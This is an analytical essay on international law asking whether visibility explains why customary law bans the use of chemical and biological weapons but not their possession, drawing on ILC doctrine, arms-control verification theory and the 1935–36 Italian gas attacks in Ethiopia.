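# Use and possession in customary law: does visibility explain why only the use of some weapons is banned for every state?

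## What is banned by custom, and what only by treaty?

Customary international law, or custom, consists of unwritten rules that bind states generally because states follow them in practice and accept them as law. Most international lawyers hold that custom forbids every state to use chemical or biological weapons. They usually trace the bans on making and keeping such weapons to treaties, which bind only the states that joined them. One explanation for the difference is visibility. Other states can see a weapon in use, trace it and protest, whereas a state that forgoes a weapon gives no visible sign of doing so and cannot easily prove that it has none. This explanation, the observability argument, is a reconstruction from points that writers on custom and on weapons law mostly make separately.

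Suppose a state that has never joined the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons outright, makes and stores tonnes of sarin, a nerve agent. War then breaks out with a neighbour, and the state's army fires sarin shells across the border. On the usual view, firing the shells breaks international law, but making and storing the sarin did not.

The Convention obliges its parties to declare and destroy such a stock, but this state never joined, and on the usual view customary law imposes no such duty. Neighbours who learn of the bunkers can complain, impose sanctions or press the government to join, but they can't say it has broken a rule. If the army fires the weapons, the state breaks the customary rule against using chemical weapons, which binds it even though it never joined the Convention. The rule would apply equally if the army shelled rebels on its own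 soil. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the ban on use as custom in civil wars as well as in wars between states, and as binding on armed groups and on states outside the Convention.

For a party to the Convention, possession alone is unlawful. The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026) describes accusations from press investigations that the Sudanese army built up a secret stockpile in 2024, and a formal US determination that Sudan's government used chemical weapons. Sudan is a party, so if the accusations are true, the stockpile was unlawful even before the army used any of it.

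### Treaty and custom

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it. After its government signs, a state ratifies the treaty under its own constitution and from then on owes the other parties the duties in the text. Between signature and ratification it has a lesser duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it has made clear that it will not join. Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 but has not ratified it. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons both let a party withdraw on about three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Its duties under the treaty end when the withdrawal takes effect.

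Customary law has no list of member states and no withdrawal clause. South Sudan has never signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the customary ban on using chemical weapons has bound it since it became independent in 2011. The only recognised way for a state to escape a customary rule is to object openly and persistently while the rule is forming, and few have succeeded.

A customary rule requires both a general practice and states' acceptance of that practice as law. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, set out this test in *Identification of customary international law* (2018). The Commission began the work under the title "Formation and evidence of customary international law" and changed it in 2013. The new title fits the conclusions, which concern how to recognise a rule that already exists. The Commission largely left open why some conduct becomes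 a rule and other conduct does not, which the observability argument tries to explain.

General practice is conduct that states follow widely and consistently. For example, nearly all coastal states have for generations let foreign merchant ships cross the strip of sea off their shores without asking permission. What governments say in diplomatic notes or write into their laws counts as practice, as does what their navies do, provided other states can learn of it. Holding back can also count as practice if a state does so knowingly.

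The second element, *opinio juris*, is that states must treat the practice as a matter of legal right or duty. Governments everywhere receive visiting presidents with a guard of honour, but a host that left it out would give offence without being accused of breaking the law. Governments also refrain from arresting foreign ambassadors, and a host that arrested one would immediately be accused of acting unlawfully. Counting how often states follow each practice would not reveal this difference. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, drew the same distinction in its 1969 judgment on the North Sea continental shelf, noting that states perform many ceremonial acts almost invariably, out of courtesy or tradition and without any sense of legal duty.

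A customary ban on gas also requires both state practice and *opinio juris*. Most armies in most wars since 1925 have fought without gas, but that alone proves little, because gas drifts with the wind and a general may avoid it for convenience. States' instructions to their own soldiers are better evidence. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, identified 161 rules and collected the practice and *opinio juris* behind each, according to the textbook chapter *The Law of Armed Conflict (International Humanitarian Law)*. Its material on chemical weapons includes the military manuals of Australia, Canada, Colombia, Germany and Kenya, among others. In 1995 the appeals chamber of the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found a general consensus among states that the ban on chemical weapons also applies in civil wars.

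### The three treaties

Treaties banned the use of chemical and biological weapons decades before they banned the weapons themselves. At The Hague in 1899, states outlawed projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas. According to the online course text *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons*, that declaration banned only their use, and its wording was so narrow that it did not cover the chlorine released from cylinders in 1915. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited chemical and biological methods of warfare generally, with no limitation to projectiles, but it did not restrict research, production or stockpiling. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993 and entered into force in 1997.

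| Treaty | Forbids use? | Forbids development? | Forbids production? | Forbids stockpiling? | Who is bound today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 (chemical and biological) | Yes, in war | No | No | No | About 145 parties by treaty; every state by custom |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | By implication | Yes | Yes | Yes | 188 parties (March 2025); nine governments outside |
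| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 193 parties (August 2025); outside are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan |

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids use only by implication. Its first article bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and retaining the weapons but omits use, which the Protocol of 1925 already covered. A state cannot use a weapon without possessing it, and the parties have declared at successive review conferences that the article also rules out use. UN accounts therefore describe a treaty that "effectively" prohibits use, as in allAfrica's *Biological Weapons 'Must Not Only Be Unthinkable but Also Impossible'*. The Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly bans use alongside development, production and stockpiling, and requires states to destroy existing stocks. Eight countries declared arsenals totaling 72,304 metric tons of agent.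 In July 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Convention, certified that the last of the declared weapons had been destroyed.

The Geneva Protocol was a weaker treaty than its row in the table suggests. On joining, 37 states entered reservations (formal limits on what a state accepts) that kept their right to retaliate if an enemy broke the Protocol first. For these states the Protocol came close to a promise not to be the first to use gas or germs. According to Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) in *Biological Weapons (Rule 73)*, a chapter of the Red Cross study, states had withdrawn 17 of the reservations by the time the study appeared in 2005. Of the 20 states that kept theirs, 18 had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bars them from possessing any biological weapon, so they could no longer lawfully retaliate with one.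 Only Angola and Israel then had both a live reservation and no duty under the Convention, and Angola has since joined. The ban on possession thus largely closed a gap in the ban on use, even though the two bans differ in legal reach.

Few states remain outside the two conventions. Four are outside the chemical one. Israel has signed it without ratifying, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. The OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025) describes continuing efforts to persuade them to join. North Korea gave no formal reply to any approach during the year under review. Egypt stays in touch through its embassy in The Hague, while Israel sent six observers to the annual conference and South Sudan sent two. Nine states are outside the biological convention, according to the Secretary-General's message on its fiftieth anniversary, published as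 the United Nations' *On 50-Year Mark, Secretary-General Urges 9 States to Join Biological Weapons Convention*. Egypt and Israel are among the nine, so neither treaty's ban on possession binds them.

Whether custom also bans possession matters most for the few states that have stayed out of the treaties, some of which other governments have long suspected of keeping such weapons. It also matters for members, since a state that withdraws is then bound only by custom. If custom bans only use, as is usually thought, a former party to the Chemical Weapons Convention could lawfully rebuild an arsenal once its notice period ended, but would still break the law by using it.

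The campaign to bring the last states into the OPCW also fits the usual view. The OPCW's members adopted an action plan for universal membership in 2003 and have since urged the remaining states to join "as a matter of urgency and without preconditions". Membership would add less if custom already barred those states from holding chemical weapons. It would still add declarations and inspections, so the campaign is only modest evidence that its backers think custom bans use but not possession.

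The UN Security Council can also bind every UN member without each one's consent. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all members to pass and enforce laws to prevent terrorists from acquiring nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Even a state outside both conventions therefore has duties concerning these weapons before anyone uses them. These duties concern weapons that private groups might acquire, and the resolution does not require the state to give up its own arsenal.

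### Rules 73 and 74

The Red Cross study is the usual reference for the claim that custom covers use. Rule 73 states that "the use of biological weapons is prohibited", and Rule 74 prohibits the use of chemical weapons. Neither rule mentions making or keeping them. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to the law of war, also limits the customary ban to use, but on different grounds. It treats the Geneva Protocol, which covers only use, as custom and therefore as binding on everyone.

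International criminal law draws a similar line between use and possession. The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes the use of chemical weapons a war crime. Its drafters took their wording from the Geneva Protocol and avoided any reference to the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, because some countries wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of the discussion. As a result, a commander who orders a gas attack can be tried at The Hague under a provision that does not cover a minister who only bought the gas.

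Rules 73 and 74 are good evidence that use is banned for everyone, but they don't mention possession, and that omission is rather poor evidence that custom allows it. The study covers humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict and has little to do with what a country stores in peacetime. In a 1995 report, written while the project was being conceived, the ICRC described the law on the conduct of hostilities as covering "mainly the use of weapons and the protection of civilians". A study of that subject would have produced rules about use whether or not custom also banned possession.

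To show that Rule 73, the ban on using biological weapons, also holds in civil wars, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck point to the drive to eliminate these weapons over the preceding three decades. They conclude that states believe such weapons "should not exist" and therefore must not be used in any circumstances. The belief they attribute to states is wider than the rule they derive from it. If states do hold that belief, it is at least the beginning of an *opinio juris* against possession. A customary ban on possession would still require proof that states regard giving up these weapons as a legal duty on everyone, including governments that never joined the Convention, and a general practice to go with it.

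Some lawyers think the possession bans have also become custom. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, takes this view of biological weapons. The observability argument assumes that the possession bans have not become custom, since otherwise there would be no difference between use and possession to explain.

On that assumption, a state that has joined no chemical weapons treaty may stockpile nerve agent but may not use it. Almost every government has accepted the bans on both possession and use by treaty, so why would only the ban on use bind the governments that have not?

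## Why would visible use produce customary law when silent non-possession does not?

The observability argument answers this question by looking at evidence. A government that claims a customary rule has to be able to show both state practice and *opinio juris*. Firing nerve gas across a border leaves evidence whether or not the attacker wants it to, whereas having no nerve gas leaves almost none. Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

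1. A state's conduct counts as practice only if other states know of it.
2. Holding back counts as practice only if the state does so deliberately.
3. Other states' silence counts as acceptance only if they knew of the conduct and had reason to react.
4. When treaty parties keep a treaty among themselves, their conduct is weak evidence of custom.
5. Outsiders can confirm that a state has no weapons only with access to its territory, which states grant by agreement.

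If all five hold, attacks, protests and visible restraint can build up into a ban on use that binds every state. A ban on possession needs a treaty, and what states do under that treaty does little to extend the ban to states that haven't joined it.

The rules on knowledge, deliberate restraint and silence come almost directly from the UN International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). They are about as settled as anything in the law on custom, because the Commission set out to describe the approach that states and courts already take. The rule on treaty parties is also widely accepted, but lawyers disagree about how much it matters. The claim about access comes from political science. No single author sets out the whole chain, so the claim that the five points together explain why custom bans only use is an inference.

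The inference also goes slightly beyond the Commission's rules, because it uses tests for recognising a rule to explain why one did or did not form. But the Commission accepts that identifying a rule may well involve looking at how it developed. Governments also apply much the same tests when deciding whether to accuse another state, and they have little reason to invoke a rule they could not prove.

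### Step 1: Other states must know of the practice

Under the United Nations commentary, a practice can count toward customary law without being public, but other states must know of it. The Commission found it difficult to see how a state's confidential conduct could help to form or identify a rule before other states learned of it.

A committee of the International Law Association, a private body of scholars and practitioners, had reached a similar view 18 years earlier. Under its *Statement of Principles Applicable to the Formation of General Customary International Law* (2000), acts count as practice only if they are public, which means that the state must have communicated them to at least one other state. The statement is about how custom forms, so it fits the observability argument more closely than the Commission's conclusions do.

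The committee reasoned that custom usually grows out of claims and responses, an idea it took from the American lawyer Myres McDougal and his associates. Suppose one state claims the right to keep foreign warships out of its coastal waters, and another sends a warship through without asking. The voyage is an implied claim that no permission is needed. If the coastal state doesn't protest, it may have tacitly conceded the point. An internal memorandum that no other government sees is neither a claim nor a response, so it does not affect customary law.

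The committee's example of a secret physical act is bugging a foreign embassy. Even if discovered, the bugging probably does not count as practice unless the state argues that it was lawful. Under the Commission's looser commentary, confidential conduct appears to count once other states know of it.

Use and possession leave very different records. When a state shells a town with sarin, the residents and the doctors who treat them know, and other governments soon find out. Restraint in war is also visible, because the enemy army knows it has not been gassed. But when a state has no chemical weapons, mainly that state knows it. It can announce the fact, and statements count as practice, but other governments then have only its word.

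Secretly keeping a weapon provides little evidence for or against a ban on possession. A government that hides its sarin and denies having any claims no right to keep it, so on the committee's view it does nothing to weaken a ban. It also gives other states nothing to condemn. Where nobody can establish a general practice accepted as law, the Commission concludes that the alleged rule does not exist, so the lack of evidence favours states that want to keep the weapon.

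Aronsson-Storrier's chapter *Customary International Law and the Requirement of Publicity* (2020) distinguishes two aspects of publicity. The first is how a state communicates its own view of its practice in relation to international law. The second is how much other states and international actors know about the act and any justification for it, and how they react. A gas attack can be public in the second sense even if the attacker never admits it. A state without chemical weapons can easily publicise its legal view, but other states can't see the conduct that is supposed to go with it.

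### Step 2: Holding back must be deliberate

Obeying a ban means not doing something, and states fail to do things for many reasons. The United Nations commentary therefore accepts only deliberate abstention as practice. The state has to be conscious of refraining in a given situation, and a court cannot simply assume that it was. Its examples are states that decline to prosecute foreign officials, decline to exercise protection for certain naturalised persons, or abstain from the use of force. In each case the state normally has an occasion to act, such as when a foreign official is within reach of its police.

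The leading case on abstention is *Lotus*, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. In 1926 the French steamship *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, and eight Turkish sailors and passengers died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch, and the two countries took the dispute to the Court. France argued that states hardly ever prosecuted over collisions on the high seas unless the ship at fault flew their own flag, and that this showed a customary duty not to prosecute. The Court disagreed because, although such prosecutions were rare, nothing showed that states had held back because they were conscious of a duty to do so.

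The International Law Association committee explained that rarely prosecuting foreign ships' officers was not enough, because the omission was too ambiguous to count without evidence of the reason for it. A state might not prosecute because its own law gave its courts no jurisdiction, because it had no interest in the case, or because it thought a court in the ship's home country more convenient. The committee contrasted this with a state that announces it will prosecute a foreign diplomat, receives a protest and then drops the case, where the reason is much easier to infer.

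Unlike the Commission, the committee thought that separate proof of *opinio juris* is usually unnecessary when practice is constant, uniform and unopposed. It made an exception for ambiguous conduct, and its main example was omissions. The two bodies therefore agreed, despite their different general tests, that unexplained restraint is not enough by itself to prove a customary rule.

Not having chemical weapons is a very ambiguous form of restraint, because a state that obeys a rule looks the same as one that never wanted the weapon. A government may have no nerve agent because it lacks the chemists or the money, has no enemy that would justify the effort, fears an accident in its own stores, or believes that the law forbids it.

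Restraint in use is ambiguous too, since an army may have purely military reasons not to use gas, so this step only partly separates use from possession. The remaining difference is that war gives an army repeated chances to use a weapon, sometimes when restraint is a military disadvantage. If an army with ample gas loses a city without using it, its enemy can at least ask why. The Commission regards conduct that goes against a state's clear interests, or carries significant costs, as more likely to reflect acceptance of a legal rule.

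The nearest equivalent for possession is a state destroying an arsenal it has built. Destruction is plainly deliberate, often expensive and usually easy to see. The countries that declared chemical arsenals have all destroyed them, but they did so because the Chemical Weapons Convention required it. Conduct under a treaty raises a separate difficulty, which is discussed in step 4.

### Step 3: Silence counts only where states knew and had reason to react

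To identify custom, the Commission looks for acceptance both among the states that engage in a practice and among those in a position to react to it. If the second group says nothing over time, their silence may show that they regard the practice as lawful. The United Nations conclusions attach two conditions. The circumstances must have called for a reaction, typically because the practice harmed the silent state's interests or rights. The state must also have been in a position to react, with knowledge of the practice and enough time and ability to respond. If it neither knew nor could have been expected to know, its silence is not evidence of acceptance.

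The International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to Norway's fishing waters in 1951. Norway measured its waters from straight lines drawn between points on its broken coast, which kept British trawlers further out. The Court held that Britain could no longer complain, because it must have known of the system, which directly affected its interests, and had failed to protest. Britain's silence would not have counted against it if Norway had kept the lines secret.

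Use of a banned weapon usually meets both conditions. The attack has a date, a victim with strong reason to complain and often a state to accuse. The resulting protests are valuable legal evidence because a government that condemns an attack as unlawful, and not merely as cruel or dangerous, publicly states its view of the law. The Commission regards such express statements as the clearest indication of *opinio juris* and lists protests among the places to find them.

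The accused state's answer can also strengthen the rule. In its 1986 judgment on US military activities in and against Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that courts should generally treat conduct inconsistent with a rule as a breach, not as the start of a new rule. A state that defends itself by appealing to an exception within the rule confirms the rule, whether or not the defence succeeds. The Commission adds that breaches weaken a rule less when the state responsible denies them or expresses support for the rule. So a government that answers an accusation of gas warfare by denying the attack, or by claiming a right to retaliate, concedes that using gas without justification would break the rule. Violations of a ban on use can therefore strengthen the ban, provided that other states notice them.

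The same exchange can happen over a stockpile. Other governments sometimes discover one, accuse its owner and receive a denial, and a known stockpile affects the interests of neighbouring states. But a stockpile injures nobody while it sits in storage, and it may grow for years without any event that would prompt a complaint. Other states can't protest against a stockpile they haven't found, so their silence doesn't show whether they accept possession as lawful.

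States don't always protest, even when an attack is public. The International Law Association committee observed that governments often regard a protest as a relatively unfriendly act, and that many states not directly affected by a practice will do nothing. Sometimes nobody can show which army fired the shells. The legal texts don't establish that use normally produces more protest than possession, which is an inference about how governments behave.

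### Step 4: Treaty parties may simply be keeping the treaty

Nearly every government has promised not to make or keep chemical weapons, but lawyers discount this as proof of a customary rule because a state that keeps its promise may only be complying with the treaty. According to the United Nations commentary, complying with a treaty obligation as a treaty obligation is not, by itself, evidence of *opinio juris*. When parties to a treaty behave alike among themselves, a court can presumably attribute their conduct to the treaty. What parties do towards non-parties, and what non-parties do towards anyone, is particularly valuable because it is evidence from outside the treaty.

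The doctrine comes largely from the North Sea continental shelf judgment of 1969. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that custom required neighbouring states to divide the seabed along a line equally distant from both coasts, as the Geneva Convention of 1958 provided. They cited about 15 cases in which states had drawn such lines. Over half of the states concerned were or soon became parties to the Convention, so the Court drew no inference from their conduct. It found no proof of a legal duty in the other states' conduct either, because their reasons could only be guessed.

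Richard Baxter, an American international lawyer, pointed out in lectures published in 1970 that as more states join a treaty, fewer are left outside it whose behaviour could show that the same rule is also custom. Thirlway, in *Professor Baxter's Legacy* (2017), describes the paradox that the more popular a rule is as a treaty provision, the smaller its chances seem of also becoming a demonstrable customary rule. For chemical weapons, only four states remain outside the treaty to provide such evidence.

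The ban on use also began in a treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which leaves open why obeying it would be better evidence of custom than obeying a treaty ban on possession. One plausible reason is that a state always uses a weapon against someone. A party to the Protocol at war with a non-party, or with rebels at home, has no duty to that enemy under the Protocol. If it still holds back, or if other states condemn it for using the weapon, the treaty does not fully explain their conduct.

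Possession offers no such contrast between parties and non-parties, because a state does not possess a weapon towards anyone in particular. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can't keep a stockpile only for use against non-parties, since any stockpile breaks its promise to the other parties. The International Law Association committee noticed the same feature in a treaty against nuclear tests. Even if a non-party had no right to complain of a test, a party that carried one out would still wrong the other parties. A party's restraint towards non-parties can therefore be attributed to the treaty as easily as its restraint towards other parties. This comparison of use with possession is a reconstruction, though each half rests on an established rule.

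Thirlway thinks the paradox is smaller than it looks. He objects to discarding what states did before they joined a treaty, since the treaty did not yet bind them. He also argues that if the parties can't contribute to custom, a court should leave them out of the total when it asks whether practice is general. If 85% of the non-parties followed the rule, that might be enough, however few they were. His illustrative 85% would require all four non-parties to the chemical weapons treaty to give up those weapons, and eight of the nine non-parties to the biological weapons treaty to do the same. This method solves the problem of having too few non-parties, but the evidence would have to come from the governments whose stores other states have the least opportunity to inspect.

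James Crawford, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, went further in his 2013 Hague lectures, proposing that very wide participation in a treaty should create a presumption of *opinio juris*. He pointed out that parties keep expressing legal views in diplomatic letters and policy statements long after ratifying. The Commission's special rapporteur on custom agreed with him that the paradox was not genuine. The Commission's commentaries are compatible with both positions, because they also treat near-universal acceptance of a treaty as "particularly indicative" of custom.

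The ban on military force is evidence that a customary rule can coexist with a near-universal treaty on the same subject. Almost every state is bound by the UN Charter's prohibition, which makes it difficult to work out separately what the customary prohibition contains, a problem that *Baxter’s Paradox and the Customary Prohibition of the Use of Force* addresses. The Court still applied customary rules on force in the Nicaragua case. But invasions are easy to see, so the example doesn't show that a customary ban on hidden conduct could also exist alongside such a treaty.

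Thirlway also considers a state that leaves a treaty. If the only custom on the matter binds a small group of states outside the treaty, and the departing state is not in that group, neither the treaty nor custom would restrain it. He notes that no recorded dispute between states has depended on Baxter's problem, so courts have not had to decide which view is right.

### Step 5: Checking for weapons takes access

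States could in principle make their non-possession visible by allowing inspections. Few do so without a treaty, and states often refuse even with one. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain these refusals by a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to prove that a state has no forbidden weapons may also show a rival where its defences are weak.

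Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period the first state can invest in weapons, and the second may or may not detect the attempt. A deal without inspections, which relies on spies, satellites and intercepted messages, can last only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet produced weapons, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within the period, and k is its cost. G is how much better the cheating state would do once armed than if caught and punished. S is the total value that the deal saves the two sides by sparing them arms races and war, and δ reduces the value of later gains. The left side is the most the cheat could lose, weighted by the chance of detection, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating. Better detection raises the left side, while a weapon that a state can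 acquire quickly and that would shift the balance of power raises the right side.

If outside observation is too poor to satisfy the condition, the watched state can let inspectors in. In the model, enough access can always make detection good enough, and there would always be a deal if inspections revealed nothing of military use. But if inspections also improve the watcher's prospects in a war, the inspected state has to fear an attack. A deal then requires a level of access high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe, and there may be no such level. This is more likely to be a problem when the weapon is small, resembles civilian goods, or can be made quickly at many sites.

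Coe and Vaynman don't discuss custom, but their model fits the observability argument well. Customary rules don't provide for inspections. Unless states agreed to inspections separately, they would have to monitor a customary ban on possession from outside, as they would under a deal without inspections, so the ban would be credible only for weapons they can observe that way.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the starkest of their three cases. The country had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It said it had no such weapons but could not convince the United States. Iraq had hidden weapons work before, so American analysts saw the lack of direct evidence as consistent with skilled concealment. Full inspections would have had to cover Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both hid the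 weapons programmes and guarded him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while Washington was trying to have him overthrown. Iraq obstructed visits to such sites, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

Between the world wars, the great powers could monitor some weapons without inspectors. Battleships were huge, took years to build and usually stood in open yards, and the British Admiralty thought that spies or the press would soon report a new one. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore limited large warships without inspections. Talks on aircraft and armies failed. Factories could switch from civil to military aircraft, and Britain feared that inspectors would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

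Cold War arms negotiations also depended on whether each side could see what the other possessed. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellites made it possible to count launchers in fixed silos. Satellites could miss intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers, so a treaty on those required on-site inspections. American officials first proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that they could not accept them on their own soil. The treaty became possible when negotiators agreed on narrower access, including a sensor at one factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing details of the others.

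Coe and Vaynman chose these cases for their variety, and the arms races they cover account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the trade-off hard to dismiss, although three cases chosen by the theory's proponents can't show how often it decides the outcome. The battleships also show that the observability argument is too simple, because possession of some weapons is visible. The argument applies to a weapon only to the extent that stocks of it are hard to see from outside, as stocks of nerve agent or anthrax are.

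The problems of access and treaty practice reinforce each other. States that want to ban possession need inspections, so they write a treaty. Lawyers then attribute these states' non-possession to the treaty, so even the best-documented restraint is weak evidence of custom.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A calculation with hypothetical figures shows how much a claim of uniform practice depends on detecting violations. Suppose that one state in five is violating a ban, whether on use or on possession, and that observers detect 90% of violations by use and 20% of violations by stockpiling, and never accuse an innocent state.

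Suppose that 80 of 100 states comply with a weapons ban and 20 violate it. If the ban is on use, and observers catch 18 of the violators, 82 states have no detected violation, and 80 of those (about 98%) comply. If the ban is on possession, and observers catch only four, 96 states have no detected violation, and 80 of those (about 83%) comply. Observers could already expect any given state to comply with 80% probability, so they learn very little from finding no stockpile.

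The gap widens when the claim covers several states. The table gives the chances for ten states with clean records, assuming each state acts independently of the others.

| | Ban on use | Ban on possession |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that observers detect a violation | 90% | 20% |
| Chance that a state with a clean record complies | 98% | 83% |
| Chance that all ten comply | 78% | 16% |
| Chance that at least nine of the ten comply | 98% | 48% |

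International courts require something like the last two rows. The International Court of Justice has required practice to be "extensive and virtually uniform", though it need not be perfect. If at least nine out of ten is enough, a lawyer who relies on clean records can make the claim about use with some confidence. The same claim about possession is a little less likely to be true than false, even though the real rate of violation is the same. With nearly 200 states instead of ten, the claim about possession would be even harder to support.

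The example ignores that a stockpile can last for decades, which gives observers more than one chance to find it. If they had an independent 20% chance every year, ten years without a discovery would raise the probability that a given state complies to about 97%, nearly the figure for use. The yearly chances are probably not independent, because a stockpile that is well hidden one year is likely to be well hidden the next. The example also gives every state the same opportunity to violate the rule, although a country at peace has no enemy to use gas against.

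More importantly, the calculation covers only conduct. Even if observers knew that all ten states had empty bunkers, they would not know whether any state kept them empty out of legal duty. The French argument in the *Lotus* case failed because it did not show that states had abstained out of legal duty, and better detection would not have changed that.

### Do prohibitions need visible practice at all?

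The Commission's own work supports an objection to this argument. In the United Nations commentary, it notes that for prohibitive rules it may be difficult to find much affirmative practice, as opposed to inaction, and that cases are more likely to depend on whether states accept the inaction as law. A critic may say that if bans ordinarily rest on inaction, the silence of non-possession is no particular obstacle, since nobody expects a state to demonstrate its compliance with the rule against torture or any other ban.

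Part of the reason is that the Commission's other conditions still apply. Other states must know of the inaction, and it must be deliberate. A war fought without gas can meet the first condition because the enemy can notice that gas was not used, and it sometimes meets the second because the circumstances suggest a choice. When a state does not build an arsenal, the first condition is met only if other states can check or are willing to take its word.

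The commentary also makes a customary rule depend more on evidence of acceptance. For use, much of that evidence comes from condemnations of actual attacks and from the accused governments' answers, which are made because someone broke the rule in public. A ban on possession is broken in public less often, so it produces less of this evidence, and many of the statements states make about it are promises under treaties, which lawyers discount.

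Visibility can explain why a ban on use becomes customary law more easily, but it still cannot explain by itself why a ban on possession has not. The United Nations commentary does not rule out a customary ban on possession, or the use of inaction to establish one. The International Law Association committee thought that a substantial showing of acceptance may make up for a relative lack of practice, if that acceptance is clear-cut and unequivocal. If enough governments declared that possessing nerve agent was unlawful for every state, including those outside the Convention, hidden stockpiles would not necessarily prevent a rule from forming. The explanation therefore also depends on governments not having made such declarations often or clearly enough.

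## Does the history of chemical weapons bear the argument out?

If the observability argument is right, gas attacks should soon become known, other governments should call them unlawful, and the accused government should deny them or plead an excuse. Stockpiles should mostly escape notice, so governments would have little basis for a rule against keeping them. Attacks since the Geneva Protocol of 1925 have largely followed this pattern, although the protests were often slow, timid or limited to breaches of a treaty. Stockpiles have not followed it, because governments knew about the largest ones for decades, yet none seems to have argued that customary law forbade them.

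| Attacks | First public complaint | Official response | What the accused government said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia, from December 1935 | Ethiopia, about a week after the first attack | The League of Nations held no impartial inquiry | It had a right to retaliate for Ethiopian atrocities |
| Iraq against Iran, from 1983 | Iran, late 1983 | UN specialists confirmed gas in March 1984 and named Iraq in March 1986 | Denial, then in July 1988 a claim that Iran had used gas first |
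| Iraq at Halabja, March 1988 | Iran and visiting journalists, within days | The Security Council condemned gas in the war in May 1988, naming nobody | Denial |
| Ghouta, Syria, August 2013 | Residents and doctors, the same day | UN inspectors confirmed sarin on 16 September 2013, naming nobody | Denial, and blame for the rebels |

### Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Its aircraft began dropping gas that December, after an Ethiopian offensive had cut some Italian supply lines, according to *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009). The main agent was sulphur mustard, which blisters the skin, eyes and lungs, and many Ethiopian soldiers fought barefoot or in sandals. The earliest attack on the list that Ethiopia's government later gave the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, took place on 22 December.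 The emperor, Haile Selassie, protested to the League by telegram on 30 December.

Foreigners saw the results at close hand, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) summarised their reports in a 1971 volume on disarmament negotiations. John Melly, who headed the British Red Cross ambulance, wrote that its advance unit had treated about 150 people for severe mustard burns in three days, many of them women, children and infants. Walter Holmes, a correspondent of *The Times*, described aircraft spraying a fine rain of corrosive liquid over the plain at Kworam. At Irga Alem, a Norwegian Red Cross doctor measured a bomb crater and smelled mustard up to 80 metres away.

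Even so, the facts remained in dispute. A Belgian lieutenant who had advised an Ethiopian army said he had been present at 70 or 80 bombardments without seeing any gas victims. The Italian Red Cross pointed out that Italian troops already held Makale on the dates Ethiopia said gas had fallen there. Grip and Hart add that Italian forces sometimes made captured foreign medical staff sign statements that the accusations were untrue.

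Few governments pressed the charge that Italy had used gas in Ethiopia. In April 1936 the League's Council recalled that the Geneva Protocol bound both countries, without declaring that Italy had broken it. Portugal's delegate condemned the use of gas whatever the reasons for it, and Australia's said that the charge, if true, stood out above every other that the two sides had made. But *Proteste inascoltate* (Carnevale 2023) shows from diplomatic archives that the great powers opposed Ethiopia's request for an impartial inquiry. Britain and France still hoped to have Italy as an ally against Germany. Sweden told the League in May that it had information suggesting gas had been used but had not felt called upon to open an inquiry.

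The ICRC, which had its own delegates in Ethiopia, also kept quiet in public. *Force versus law* (1998), a study of the ICRC's conduct in this war, cites minutes from July 1936 in which the organisation's president said the Committee had been silent because it did not know the truth. The study also records that Italy's justification changed. In October 1935 Mussolini authorised gas as a last resort "to overcome enemy resistance" and did not mention the enemy's methods of war until 28 December, after the attacks had begun.

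In its official answer on 30 April 1936, Italy argued that the Protocol left intact the right of reprisal, under which a state may commit an otherwise unlawful act to make an enemy stop breaking the laws of war. Italy accused Ethiopian forces of torturing and beheading prisoners and of using expanding bullets. It did not officially acknowledge the gas attacks until 1996.

The protests over Ethiopia are seriously weak as evidence of custom, because Italy and Ethiopia were both parties to the Geneva Protocol and governments that condemned Italy may only have been holding it to its promise. SIPRI drew this conclusion in its 1973 volume *CBW and the Law of War* and looked instead at what happened afterwards. Armies did not use lethal gas in many later colonial wars, even though the Protocol's application was doubtful and gas would have been as tempting as it was to the Italians. SIPRI also observed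 that one successful use of a weapon undercuts the claim that armies later held back because the weapon was immature. Ethiopia had shown that mustard gas worked against soldiers without protection.

### Iraq against Iran and the Kurds, 1983–88

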